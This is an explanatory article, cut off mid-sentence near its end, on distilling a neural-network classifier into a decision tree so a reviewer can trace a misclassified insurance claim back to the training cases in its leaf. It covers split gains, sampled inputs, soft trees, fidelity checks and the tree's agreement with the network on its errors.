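# Using a distilled decision tree to trace a classifier's errors to its training data

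## What a distilled tree is and why it is used to trace errors

A distilled tree is a small decision tree that imitates a larger, less readable classifier. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email. Many of the most accurate classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell by inspecting one why it classified a particular email as it did. A decision tree uses a short series of simple tests that anyone can follow. So a person investigating a network's mistake can train a tree on the network's answers, follow the misclassified input through the tree, and find the network's training examples that reach the same endpoint. They can then start looking for bad data among those examples.

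### The reviewer's problem

A hypothetical insurer holds files on 8,192 past claims. Each file gives the amount claimed, whether the claimant was at fault, the age of the policy and a free-text description of what happened, along with a label, fraudulent or genuine, that a claims handler entered when closing the file. A file together with its label is a training case. The insurer trains a neural network on these cases, meaning that a program adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) until the network's answers on them come close to the labels. The network then classifies new claims and gets 6% of them wrong. This example, whose numbers are invented, is a variant of a car-insurance example that *PALM* (Krishnan and Wu, 2017) uses for much the same purpose.

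A reviewer is given one of the 60, a claim for 7,400 dollars on a policy four months old. The network classified it as genuine, and an investigator later showed it to be fraudulent. The reviewer has to find out whether the training data caused the error. Handlers may have closed several similar claims as genuine without checking them carefully, or the files may contain almost no similar claims. The data may also be fine, and the fault may lie in how the engineers built the network. Rereading all the files at five minutes each would take about seventeen weeks of full-time work for this one error, so she needs to know which files to open first. Krishnan and Wu add that she will then want to know how far the cases in those files differ from the misjudged one, and whether the differences are real or come from systematic errors in the data.

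A neural network contains no list of that kind. Every training case shifts the parameters slightly, and every later answer depends on the parameters as a whole, so all 8,192 claims contributed, in unequal amounts, to the network calling this one genuine. The insurer could measure these contributions, which researchers call influence, by removing or relabelling some cases, retraining the network and seeing how far the answer moves, but there are far too many groups of cases to try them all.

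Reading the parameters doesn't help much either. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, attributed part of the difficulty to the number of parameters, and he had in mind networks with hundreds or thousands of them. A speech-recognition network that Google researchers described in 2015 had about 85 million. Even a smaller network would be hard to read, because the effect of one input feature can depend on the values of the others, and a concept that a person would recognise is often spread across many internal units, each of which plays a part in several concepts. A worse problem for the reviewer, described in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017), is that a network's answers can rest on a very large number of weak statistical regularities in the training data, and nothing inside the network separates the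 real regularities from accidents of sampling.

She needs a readable grouping of the past claims that matches how the network sorts them. Pulling the claims that look most like this one, without using the network, may not provide that, because the network can classify two claims differently even if they differ by only a few dollars and one word of the description. Krishnan and Wu consider a plain search for the nearest cases unreliable because the boundary between a network's classes can be very intricate.

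### How a decision tree sorts cases

A decision tree begins with one test on the input. The outcome selects a branch, which leads to another test, and so on until no tests are left. A tree for the insurer's claims might first test whether the amount is over 5,000 dollars. If it is, the next test is whether the policy is less than a year old. If not, the next test is whether the claimant was at fault. The reviewer's claim is for more than 5,000 dollars on a policy less than a year old, and there are no further tests after those two.

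The sequence of tests an input goes through is its path, and the path ends at a leaf. Each leaf assigns one class to every input that reaches it. The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests on any path, which is two in this case. If every test has two outcomes, each further level can at most double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, which is four at depth two and 32 at depth five.

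A leaf also defines a region of the input space, here all claims above 5,000 dollars on policies under a year old. Each of the 8,192 training cases falls into exactly one leaf, as any new input does, so the reviewer can list the training cases that share a leaf with her claim. She can then examine those files, but sharing a leaf does not show that the cases caused the error. To show that, someone has to change the cases and retrain the network.

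Blockeel, Devos and colleagues (2023) review some four decades of work in *Decision trees*. They write that people call trees interpretable because each prediction comes from a short series of simple tests. Decision trees became popular in the 1980s through two programs, CART from statistics and ID3 from computer science. Both programs grow a tree from the top down. They pick the test that gives the most information about the class, split the data by the test's outcome, and repeat the process within each part.

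The description field is the main reason the insurer doesn't use a tree in the first place. Trees tend to do less well on raw text, images and sound, as Blockeel and colleagues note, because the useful features have to be constructed and don't reduce to a few tests on the raw input. The loss of accuracy can be large. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Frosst and Hinton trained a tree of depth eight directly on the labels and got at most 94.45% of the test images right, against 99.21% for a neural network. The tree made about seven times as many errors, even though it was a flexible kind in which each test uses the whole image. An insurer that switched to a tree might well understand its errors better but make more of them.

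### Copying the network's answers

So the insurer keeps the network and trains a tree beside it, with the network as the teacher and its answers as the labels. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called knowledge distillation, a name Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They justified the procedure by treating a model's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs. People tend to identify that knowledge with the model's parameter values, they observed, which makes it hard to see how the knowledge could survive a change of form. If the knowledge is the mapping, then any model that computes the same mapping holds it, and a tree is as good a candidate as another network. Whether a small tree can come close enough has to be measured.

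Before the practice was called distillation, researchers in the late 1980s began trying to extract if-then rules from trained networks, often by searching through the possible rules and checking each one against the network. The number of rules to search grows exponentially with the number of features. With n yes-or-no features there are 3^n rules of the simplest kind, since a rule can require a feature, require its absence or ignore it. At 20 features that is about 3.5 billion rules. Craven describes the remedies of the time, such as limiting the length of the rules or assuming that the network's units behave like on-off switches, and the drawbacks of each.

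In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* replaced the search through rules with ordinary learning from examples. Their program, TREPAN, uses the network to label the network's training cases and grows a tree from those labels. When too few training cases reach some part of the tree to choose a good test there, TREPAN generates artificial cases that would reach it and uses the network to label those too. It doesn't use the network's parameters, so it can work on any classifier that returns an answer.

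Craven and Shavlik wanted to read what a network had learned, but the researchers who took up the idea in the following decade mostly wanted smaller models. In 2006 Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil published a method they called model compression, which runs unlabelled data through a large ensemble (a set of models whose predictions are combined) and trains a single small network on the resulting scores. Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, report that the small networks in that work had a thousandth of the parameters and were often just as accurate. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean then refined the method by training the small model on the probability that the large one gives to every class. They included the wrong classes because their probabilities show which classes the large model treats as similar. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained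 in the ordinary way and 74 when it also had to match a large network's probabilities. The large network made 67.

In 2017, Frosst and Hinton returned to distilling a neural network into a tree, with the aim of explaining the network's decisions. Their tree's accuracy on digit classification rose from 94.45% to 96.76% when they trained it on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions, which closed about half the gap between the tree and the network.

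Earlier explanations of predictions mostly named features, such as the amount or the policy's age, which may be what a claimant wants. Krishnan and Wu argued that a developer who has to repair the classifier also needs to trace an error back to training data. They used a decision tree to divide the data into parts, with a separate model in each part. A plain distilled tree partly serves both purposes, because the path to a leaf shows the features used and the leaf holds cases.

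### Three labels for every claim

A distilled tree can differ from the network it copies. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, class such stand-in models as after-the-fact explanations, which they distinguish from the transparency of a model that people can inspect directly, and warn that these explanations can be misleading or unstable. To notice when the tree differs from the network, the reviewer has to distinguish three labels for every claim. The recorded label is the one in the file. A handler entered it for a training case, and a new claim gets one when an investigator settles it. The teacher's label is the class that the network assigns, and the tree's label is the class on the leaf that the claim reaches.

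| Invented claim | Recorded label | Teacher's label | Tree's label | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fraudulent | fraudulent | fraudulent | No error |
| B | fraudulent | genuine | genuine | The teacher erred and the tree copied the error |
| C | fraudulent | genuine | fraudulent | The teacher erred and the tree did not copy the error |
| D | genuine | genuine | fraudulent | The tree alone erred |

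A reviewer can trace the teacher's error on claim B. The claim is fraudulent, but its path describes a set of claims that the teacher mostly labels genuine. Claim C is less useful to her, even though the tree's label matches the record. It falls in a leaf of claims that the teacher mostly labels fraudulent, which doesn't help explain why the teacher labeled this one genuine.

All three labels can be wrong, including the recorded one. If a handler closed a fraudulent claim as genuine, the training data contains a wrong label, but the network may still call that claim fraudulent because hundreds of similar claims were labelled fraudulent. Ba and Caruana list this among the reasons why a model trained on a teacher's outputs can beat one trained on the original labels, since the teacher has filtered out some of the mistakes. This helps someone who wants a good small model, but the reviewer is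 looking for those mistakes, so she has to keep the recorded labels and compare them with the teacher's, even though the tree never learned from them.

The three labels give two scores, accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is agreement with the truth, which in practice means with the recorded labels of cases held back from training. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the tree and the teacher give the same class. A tree can do well on one and less well on the other, as Craven and Shavlik found when they measured both. In recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), the teacher network was right on 90.6% of test cases and the extracted tree on 87.6%, but the two agreed on only 85.7%. On a heart-disease task, the network was right on 84.5% and the tree on 81.8%, and they agreed on 94.1%.

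These figures also allow an estimate of how many of the network's errors the tree copied, which Craven and Shavlik did not report. Both tasks have two classes, so whenever the network and tree disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. On the promoters, the network was wrong on 9.4% of cases, the tree on 12.4%, and they disagreed on 14.3%. The sum of the two error rates counts each shared error twice and each disagreement once, so the shared errors come to half of 9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3, or 3.75% of cases. The tree therefore copied about 40% of the network's errors. The same calculation for heart disease gives about 90%. This share is the tree's fidelity on errors, and it matters more to the reviewer than either headline score. With a tree like the promoter one, most of the misjudged inputs she tried to trace would be errors the tree had not copied, like claim C.

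## Distilling the classifier into a tree

The insurer can build a distilled tree with ordinary decision-tree software, but it has to change the labels the software learns from and add a final step that ordinary distillation omits.

1. Choose the inputs from which to grow the tree. The simplest choice is the 8,192 past claims.
2. Run the teacher on each input and note the class it assigns.
3. Grow the tree on these teacher's labels, one test at a time, until the paths reach a chosen depth or no further test helps.
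4. Give each leaf the class that the teacher assigns to most of the inputs there.
5. Send the original training cases down the finished tree and store the leaf that each one reaches, beside its recorded label and its teacher's label.

Someone who only wants a readable copy of the classifier can stop once the leaves have their classes. For example, the algorithm in *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics* (Bastani, Bastani and Kim) returns only the tests and the leaf classes. The reviewer also needs the stored list. From the tests alone, she can learn that her claim belongs with claims over 5,000 dollars on policies less than a year old, but not which files those are.

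The list should contain every real training case exactly once, even if the tree grew from different inputs. Those inputs may include artificial cases, leave out some real ones or repeat others. Bastani and colleagues, for example, repeated the records of diabetic patients in their training data because only 11.8% of the patients had diabetes. A reviewer who counted cases per leaf in such data would count the same patient several times.

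### Choosing each test

A good test separates inputs that the teacher classifies differently. To measure this, the software needs a number for how mixed a group of inputs is, and the usual one is the Gini impurity. If p_k is the share of the group to which the teacher assigns class k, then

Gini = 1 − Σ p_k²

This is the probability that two inputs drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different teacher's labels. It is zero when the teacher puts the whole group in one class and reaches its maximum of 0.5, for two classes, at an even split. A test divides a group of n inputs into n_L on the left and n_R on the right, and its gain is the impurity it removes:

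Gain = Gini(group) − (n_L/n) × Gini(left) − (n_R/n) × Gini(right)

The software computes the gain for every feature and every possible threshold and keeps the test with the largest gain.

Suppose the insurer's network labels 1,024 of the 8,192 claims fraudulent and the other 7,168 genuine. The shares are 0.125 and 0.875, so the impurity is 1 − 0.125² − 0.875² = 0.2188. The test "amount over 5,000 dollars" puts 2,048 claims in one group, of which the network labels 768 fraudulent, for an impurity of 0.4688. The other 6,144 claims include 256 labeled fraudulent, for an impurity of 0.0799. The average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.25 × 0.4688 + 0.75 × 0.0799 = 0.1771. The gain is therefore 0.2188 − 0.1771 = 0.0417, much larger than the gain from either of two alternative tests.

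| Test at the top of the tree | Labelled fraudulent by the network, if yes | Labelled fraudulent by the network, if no | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount over 5,000 dollars | 768 of 2,048 | 256 of 6,144 | 0.0417 |
| Claimant at fault | 640 of 4,096 | 384 of 4,096 | 0.0020 |
| Policy less than a year old | 192 of 2,048 | 832 of 6,144 | 0.0007 |

Some programs use entropy, −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, instead of the Gini impurity. The amount also ranks first by entropy here, with a gain of 0.118 bits, and the two measures often lead to the same tests.

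The age of the policy is nearly useless as a test at the top of the tree, but it is the best test among the 2,048 large claims. The network labels 128 of the 1,024 claims on newer policies fraudulent, against 640 of the 1,024 on older ones, so the split has a gain of 0.125 within that group. The leaf for newer policies is therefore labeled genuine, and the leaf for older ones fraudulent. The reviewer's claim, 7,400 dollars on a four-month-old policy, falls in the newer-policy leaf, where the network labels 896 of the 1,024 training cases genuine. A fraud investigator would probably expect newer policies to be riskier, so this pattern is a reason to look at those files.

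The best test for splitting the small claims is whether the claimant was at fault. It produces two leaves of 3,072 claims each, one with 224 fraud labels and the other with 32. Both leaves are classified as genuine, so merging them would not change any classification. The reviewer should still keep them separate, because merging would double the number of files she has to consider for any error in either leaf.

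### Real claims and artificial ones

If the network reproduces every recorded label on the past claims it was trained on, a tree trained on the network's labels for those claims would be the same as one trained on the recorded labels. To find where the network's labels differ from the handlers', the insurer would need the network's probabilities, or inputs that were not in its training data.

The past claims may also be too few for a deep tree. A full tree of depth ten has 1,024 leaves, so the 8,192 claims would average eight per leaf. Frosst and Hinton warn that the lower tests in a tree tend to fit chance patterns in the sample unless the training set is exponentially large compared with the depth.

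Extra inputs ease both problems, and the network can label as many as the insurer likes. Claims that are still open would be a good choice because they are real. If there are too few, a program can generate more inputs. TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's program from the 1990s, did this only where there were too few real cases, whereas Bastani and colleagues do it at every node of the tree.

They begin by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs. This is a set of bell-shaped clouds, each with a weight φ_j and, for every feature i, a mean μ_ji and a spread σ_ji. Within one cloud the features vary independently. The path to a node restricts each feature to an interval from s_i to t_i, such as an amount above 5,000 dollars and a policy age between zero and one year. Because the features are independent, the part of a cloud that lies inside all the intervals is a simple product, and the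 weight of cloud j at this node is proportional to

φ_j × Π_i [Φ((t_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji) − Φ((s_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. To make one input, the program picks a cloud with a probability proportional to these weights and draws each feature from that cloud's bell curve, cut off at the ends of the interval. The teacher then labels the result. Every input made this way is certain to reach the node, so the program can estimate the gains there from as many inputs as it wants. It splits whichever leaf in the whole tree offers the largest gain and continues until the tree has its allotted size.

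A shorter paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), compared these trees with ordinary ones grown on the teacher's labels for the training cases alone. All the trees had 31 nodes. Agreement with the teacher was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections. For a random forest (an ensemble of many trees) trained on breast cancer data, sampling raised the score from 0.945 to 0.957. In identifying the origin of wines, it raised the score from 0.890 to 0.938 with a forest as the teacher, and from 0.905 to 0.913 with a neural network. The sampled trees also scored higher on the two other tasks. But the cancer data held only 569 cases and the wine data 178, and extra inputs should help most when real ones are scarce.

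Artificial inputs improve the tree's tests, but they don't give the reviewer more training records to examine. In their diabetes study, Bastani and colleagues trained on about 405 real patients, 70% of the 578 from one healthcare provider, and drew 1,000 artificial patients for each node. A tree with 16 leaves, the largest size they compared, would average about 25 real training patients per leaf, and a leaf reached through several rare diagnoses might have none. If the insurer's misjudged claim landed in an empty leaf, the reviewer would at least learn that the training data contained no claims of that description.

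The insurer would have another problem, because its network takes a free-text description as input, and one can't be drawn from a bell curve. The insurer could pair descriptions from real claims with artificial amounts and policy ages, but some combinations would make no sense, and the network's outputs for them would be a poor guide to how it classifies real claims.

An odd branch in the tree is a reason to go back to the real records. Bastani and colleagues showed their diabetes tree to three physicians, who noticed one such branch. It covered patients over 50 with high cholesterol and no recent pre-operative examination. The default class for these patients was high risk, but the tree classified them as low risk if they also had a fungal nail infection, abdominal pain or blood in the urine, or took a certain arthritis drug. The physicians knew of no reason for any of these to lower the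 risk of diabetes. They suggested that patients with more diagnoses see their doctors more often, and that the doctors had already done something about the risk.

The researchers checked the physicians' explanation against the records of 375 other providers. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no visit in the past year had diabetes more often than those with one visit, as predicted. This check required real patients, because artificial ones have a label from the forest but no diagnosis.

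### Classes, scores and features

Classes are coarse training targets. The insurer's network computes a probability of fraud, and it classifies claims at 2% and 49% alike as genuine, although a small change could change the second classification to fraud. Separating these two claims does not improve the fit of a tree trained on classes.

Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, trained trees on the network's logits instead. A logit is the raw score z_k that a network computes for class k before its last step turns the scores into probabilities with the formula e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j). They chose logits because very small probabilities have almost no effect on training. In their example, a network that recognises a dog gives "cow" a probability of one in a million and "car" one in a billion, and this difference has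 little effect on the tree unless it is trained on the logits.

With numbers as targets, the impurity of a group becomes the average squared distance between each input's scores and the group's mean scores. Each leaf stores its mean scores, and the tree predicts the class with the highest mean score. Liu and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and on positions from the game Connect Four, where the task is to predict the outcome for the first player. They compared the results with ordinary trees grown on the recorded labels, once with Gini and once with entropy. The table gives the share of test cases each model got right.

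| Task | Depth | Tree trained on logits | Better ordinary tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 6 | 71.19% | 68.49% | 99.25% |
| Digits | 8 | 81.25% | 80.07% | 99.25% |
| Digits | 10 | 86.55% | 84.50% | 99.25% |
| Connect Four | 6 | 69.43% | 68.35% | 86.62% |
| Connect Four | 8 | 70.70% | 67.50% | 86.62% |
| Connect Four | 10 | 73.42% | 70.44% | 86.62% |

Liu and colleagues report a gain of about 1 to 5 points over ordinary trees of the same depth. Compared with the better ordinary tree at each depth, the gain is 0.8 to 3.2 points. These are gains in accuracy, not fidelity. Liu and colleagues also didn't train a tree on the network's predicted classes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using the network's scores in particular and how much from using its outputs in any form.

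A tree trained on logits may use its few tests to sort claims that the network already classifies as genuine with great confidence, which is a drawback for the reviewer's purpose. This can happen because the distance between a 2% and a 0.01% chance of fraud is 5.3 on the logit scale, while the distance between 49% and 2% is only 3.9. Training on probabilities avoids this by giving more weight to differences near the boundary.

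The insurer also has to choose which features the tree can test, and these needn't be the network's own inputs. Tests on columns such as the amount and the policy's age are easy to read. The description would have to be turned into columns, perhaps including one for whether it mentions a witness. If the network relies on something in the text that no column captures, the tree can't reproduce its effect on the network's output.

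The alternative is to grow the tree on the values in one of the network's internal layers, which include whatever the network has extracted from the text. This tree may follow the network more closely, but its tests would look like "unit 37 above 0.8". The reviewer couldn't interpret the path, but she could still open the files in the leaf and look for what they have in common.

### Soft trees

Part of the gap between the trees and the network on digits comes from the form of the tests. Each one compares a single pixel, out of 784, with a threshold. The tree that Frosst and Hinton distilled, whose tests use the whole image, doesn't send an input firmly one way or the other. At each inner node it computes the probability of going right:

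p(x) = σ(β(x·w + b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the input, w is a list of learned weights, one for each pixel, and b is a learned constant. A larger β moves the probability of taking each branch closer to 0 or 1. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, and each leaf holds a fixed distribution over the classes.

Frosst and Hinton fix the size of the tree in advance and adjust all its parameters together by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Training often got stuck with a node sending nearly all inputs to one side, so they added a penalty that pushes each node towards an even split. They made the penalty weaker at lower levels, where an uneven split may be right.

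The distilled soft tree was much more accurate than single-pixel trees. It reached 96.76% on digits, compared with 81.25% for the equally deep tree that Liu and colleagues trained on logits. On Connect Four, the soft tree reached 80.60% and Liu and colleagues' tree 70.70%. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different networks and test sets, but gaps of 10 to 15 points are too large for those differences alone to explain. Distillation itself made a smaller difference. Without a teacher, the soft tree reached 78.63% on Connect Four, and in recognising printed letters, a teacher raised the accuracy of a depth-nine soft tree from 78.0% to 81.0%.

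The soft tree is poorly suited to tracing because σ never quite reaches zero or one, so every input reaches every leaf with some probability. In a tree with four leaves, a claim that goes right at the top with probability 0.6 and right again with probability 0.7 reaches the rightmost leaf with probability 0.42, and the remaining 0.58 is spread over the other three. Each leaf therefore contains all 8,192 training cases to some degree, and there is no single set of files to hand to the reviewer.

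The insurer could assign each claim to its most probable leaf. Frosst and Hinton also use that leaf for the tree's answer, because averaging over all the leaves is only marginally more accurate and makes every node part of the explanation. But then a training case that reaches the leaf with probability 0.99 would be listed the same way as one that reaches it with probability 0.42.

The tests are also harder to read. A soft tree of depth eight has 255 inner nodes, each with 784 weights for the digit images. Frosst and Hinton display the weights as pictures, in which a person can sometimes make out the stroke that separates a 3 from an 8. The weights on the amount, the policy's age and forty other columns can't be shown as a recognizable picture.

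### Growing many trees and keeping one

An ordinary decision tree, grown one test at a time, depends on the particular cases used to grow it and will overfit them if its size isn't limited. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) built TRUSTEE, a program that grows hundreds of trees and returns one. Engineers use it to check whether a classifier of network traffic has learned something sensible.

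TRUSTEE starts with a pool of the training cases, labeled by the teacher. It draws a random sample, 30% of the data in the suggested settings, and grows a tree on part of it. It then tests the tree on the rest of the sample. If the tree and the teacher label a case differently, TRUSTEE adds another copy of it to the pool with the teacher's label, so that later samples contain more of these cases. After 50 trees, it keeps the one with the highest fidelity and prunes it to the branches that classify the most inputs (ten branches by default). TRUSTEE repeats this process ten times and returns the pruned tree that agrees best, on average, with the other nine.

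Jacobs and colleagues tried the method on seven published systems and report fidelities of 0.99 or 1.00, measured by F1 for classifiers. Such scores can require large trees. The tree for a random forest that detects network attacks had 899 nodes before pruning. Cutting it to three branches made it readable. Its first test showed that the forest's answers for one attack, Heartbleed, matched a single threshold on the size of the server's largest reply. The data contained very few examples of that attack. The quarter set aside for testing had only three, compared with about 680,000 of the most common one.

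Another of the seven was a neural network that distinguishes encrypted VPN traffic from other traffic. TRUSTEE's tree had three nodes, tested three bytes and had a fidelity of 1.00. Jacobs and colleagues then altered those three bytes in the VPN samples so that the tree's rules would misclassify all of them. The network's F1 score stayed at 0.955, and fell to 0.398 only when they scrambled the first 128 bytes. Many bytes in this data carried the same information, so the network could use bytes other than the tree's three. A tree can therefore match its teacher's output on every case in a dataset and still divide the cases by features that the teacher doesn't need.

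TRUSTEE's pruning is better suited to an engineer who wants an overview than to a reviewer who has one error to explain. Jacobs and colleagues argue that rarely used branches mostly reflect overfitting and can be ignored when the aim is to explain most of a classifier's decisions. But a misclassified claim may well be unusual, and pruning would group it into a large region with thousands of ordinary claims.

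### Correcting a tree, and searching for the best one

A tree that disagrees with its teacher can also be corrected in place. *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2025) does this for a boosted tree, a teacher that adds up the outputs of many small trees and classifies by whether the total is positive.

One example is a bank that decides on loans. The current tree approves an applicant who earns between 20,000 and 30,000 dollars and has a permanent job, but the teacher refuses. The program looks for a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the teacher's answer whatever the other facts are. Here, a salary of no more than 30,000 dollars is enough, so the rule is to refuse anyone with such a salary. The program finds the paths in the tree that are compatible with the rule but end in approval, and changes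 their leaves to refusal. In the example it changes one leaf, which also corrects the tree for applicants with permanent jobs in the same salary range who have never repaid a loan. It then removes tests that no longer affect the tree's answer.

Because the rule holds for the teacher without exception, a correction can't break an answer that already matched the teacher's, so each correction shrinks the set of disagreements. Retraining the tree on extra examples doesn't guarantee this, and in the experiments some corrected cases went wrong again later. On all 13 datasets, correction brought the tree to 100% agreement with the teacher on the test cases. But those same cases had triggered the corrections, so the figure doesn't predict agreement on new cases.

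The main drawback is the tree's size. On a dataset about the biodegradation of chemicals, the median tree grew from 183 nodes to 76,331 in 47 corrections, while retraining reached 90.85% agreement with 339 nodes. A tree with two branches at every test and 76,331 nodes has about 38,000 leaves, and the dataset has only 1,054 cases, so nearly all the leaves must be empty. Audemard and colleagues wanted a model from which a computer can quickly derive explanations, and a huge tree is acceptable for that purpose. A reviewer who wants a group of training cases to inspect would get little from it. But on compas, a dataset of criminal defendants, the median tree shrank from 1,022 nodes to 465.

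Another approach is to search for an optimal tree, which is the best of all trees of a given size by some measure, such as agreement with the teacher. A greedy method instead grows the tree one test at a time, taking the largest immediate gain and never reconsidering, so it can miss a pair of tests that would work well together. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that methods which look beyond the next test give smaller trees and overfit less. They keep the greedy method because it handles larger problems and they think people find it natural to begin with the most informative feature.

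Exact copies are even harder to build. A program called Born-Again Tree Ensembles builds a single tree that gives the same answer as a random forest on every possible input. Audemard and colleagues ran its faster, heuristic version on their datasets, with forests of only ten shallow trees and a four-hour limit, and it finished on two of them. One tree had 281,752 nodes. The other, for the compas dataset, had 7,806,968, although compas contains only 6,172 cases.

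### When a small tree exists and can be found

The software alone does not explain these sizes. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Audemard and colleagues cite a proof by de Colnet and Marquis that turning a boosted tree into an equivalent decision tree takes exponential space in the worst case. A simple function can cause this kind of growth. Suppose a teacher classifies a claim as fraudulent whenever an odd number of 13 yes-or-no features are true. Changing any one feature changes the class, so every path has to test all 13, and the tree needs 2^13, or 8,192, leaves, as many as the insurer has training cases.

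Greedy growth fails on this teacher for another reason. If all combinations of features are equally common, exactly half the claims are fraudulent whatever the value of any single feature, so every possible first test has a gain of zero. The software has no basis for choosing a test until it has already tested 12 of the 13 features.

Bastani and colleagues prove two results about their sampling method. One applies when all d features are yes-or-no and the tree may test every feature on a path. The tree then matches the teacher on every input, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of sampled inputs is of the order of

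2^(d+3) × log d × log(1/δ) / Δ²

The proof assumes that the best test at every node has a gain at least Δ higher than the runner-up's, and that the majority class at every leaf leads by at least Δ. With 20 features, the first factor alone is about 8.4 million. For the odd-number teacher, the gains are tied, so Δ is zero and the result provides no guarantee.

The other result covers trees of a fixed size and features of any kind. With enough sampled inputs per node, the distilled tree agrees, on a share of inputs as close to 100% as desired, with the tree that the greedy method would grow given the teacher's answer for every input. The result requires that no two tests tie exactly for the best, but the gap between the best and second best can be any size. More sampling removes the effect of chance in the sample, but it can't bring a small tree closer to the teacher than the greedy method allows.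 The insurer's four-leaf tree disagrees with the network on 768 of the 8,192 training claims, and more sampling would not make four leaves enough to match the network.

Distillation is therefore efficient when a small tree can reproduce most of the network's answers on the inputs that occur in practice, and when each test added while growing that tree produces a detectable gain by itself. The insurer cannot use either theorem to check these conditions in advance from the network's parameters. It has to grow the tree and compare the tree's answers with the network's on claims that were not used to build either one.

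## Checking that the tree agrees with the classifier and can be reproduced

Before the reviewer follows her claim down the insurer's tree and opens any files, she should test for two problems. The tree may classify the claim differently from the network, in which case its path wouldn't explain the network's classification. The same procedure might also produce a different tree on a second run, which could lead her to different files.

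### Fidelity by class and by leaf

The insurer should measure fidelity, the tree's agreement with the network, on claims that neither model has learned from, because a tree can match the network on the claims used to grow it partly by fitting chance patterns. Measuring fidelity doesn't require recorded labels, so the insurer can use as many claims as it likes, including open ones.

Suppose the four-leaf tree agrees with the network on 906 of 1,000 new claims.

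| Group of new claims | Claims | Tree agrees with network | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 906 | 90.6% |
| Network's class is genuine | 875 | 828 | 94.6% |
| Network's class is fraudulent | 125 | 78 | 62.4% |
| Leaf: large claim, newer policy | 125 | 109 | 87.2% |
| Leaf: large claim, older policy | 125 | 78 | 62.4% |
| Leaf: small claim, claimant at fault | 375 | 348 | 92.8% |
| Leaf: small claim, claimant not at fault | 375 | 371 | 98.9% |

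The tree's overall fidelity of 90.6% is only 3.1 percentage points higher than that of a tree with no tests. The network classifies 87.5% of the claims as genuine, so a single leaf labelled genuine would match it on all of those claims and still be useless to the reviewer. When one class is rare, a tree can score well by matching the teacher on the common one. The insurer should therefore check fidelity for each class separately. Here the tree matches the network on only 78 of the 125 claims that the network classifies as fraudulent.

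The figures for each leaf show that half of the 94 disagreements are among large claims on older policies, although that leaf holds only an eighth of the claims. If the tree were bigger, the insurer could train a second small tree to predict whether the first one agrees with the network. The second tree's paths would describe the areas of disagreement using the same kind of tests as the first.

Lu and Lee (2025) use a related measure in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, which presents their method, KDDT. They grow a further subtree on the teacher's outputs under each leaf of a small tree and measure how much impurity the subtree removes. They weight this reduction by the share of real cases in the leaf and divide it by the total impurity that the enlarged tree removes. A high value means that the teacher makes many distinctions within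 the leaf that the small tree misses.

On 506 records of Boston house prices, the small tree accounted for 74.5% of the total when the teacher was a random forest, but only 26.3% when the teacher was a support vector machine. In the second case, two of the small tree's leaves contained no real records. The index compares the small tree with a larger tree, not with the teacher, so it can't detect anything that both trees miss.

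### From overall fidelity to fidelity on errors

The reviewer is interested only in the 60 claims, out of 1,000, that the network got wrong. Overall fidelity can be high even when fidelity on errors, the tree's agreement with the network on those 60 claims, is low.

Let F be the overall fidelity and e the share of inputs that the teacher misclassifies. The tree and the teacher then disagree on a share 1 − F of all inputs. In the worst case, every disagreement falls on one of the teacher's errors. The errors that the tree copies then make up e − (1 − F) of all inputs, or none if 1 − F is larger than e. Dividing by e gives

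fidelity on errors ≥ max(0, 1 − (1 − F)/e)

With e at 6%, a tree with 92% fidelity might copy none of the network's errors, because the 8% of inputs on which the two disagree could include every error. At 97% fidelity, the tree must copy at least half the errors. To guarantee that it copies at least 90%, its overall fidelity would need to be 99.4%. The bound weakens as the network becomes more accurate. If the network erred on only 3% of claims, a tree with 97% fidelity might copy none of the errors.

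The true value can be well above the bound. For the promoter tree from the 1990s, the bound is zero, but the tree copied about 40% of the network's errors. For the heart-disease tree, the bound is 62%, and the tree copied about 90%. Still, there is reason to expect a tree to match the classifier less often on errors than on ordinary inputs, because errors are often unusual or borderline cases, where a few simple tests are least likely to reproduce the classifier's answers. So the insurer has to measure fidelity on errors directly, using held-out claims that investigators have settled.

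Suppose the tree agrees with the network on 48 of the 60 known errors, or 80%. Class imbalance can inflate this figure too. Of the 60 errors, 45 are frauds the network missed and 15 are genuine claims it called fraudulent. The tree agrees with the network on 42 of the missed frauds but only six of the false alarms. The tree with no tests, which calls every claim genuine, would agree on all 45 missed frauds, or 75% of the errors, and its only leaf would contain all 8,192 training claims. The insurer should therefore report the tree's agreement separately for each kind of error, along with the number of training cases in the leaves.

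### How many known errors are enough

Sixty errors are a small sample, so the 80% needs a confidence interval. The Wilson interval works well for shares and small counts. If the tree copies a share p of n errors, the interval is

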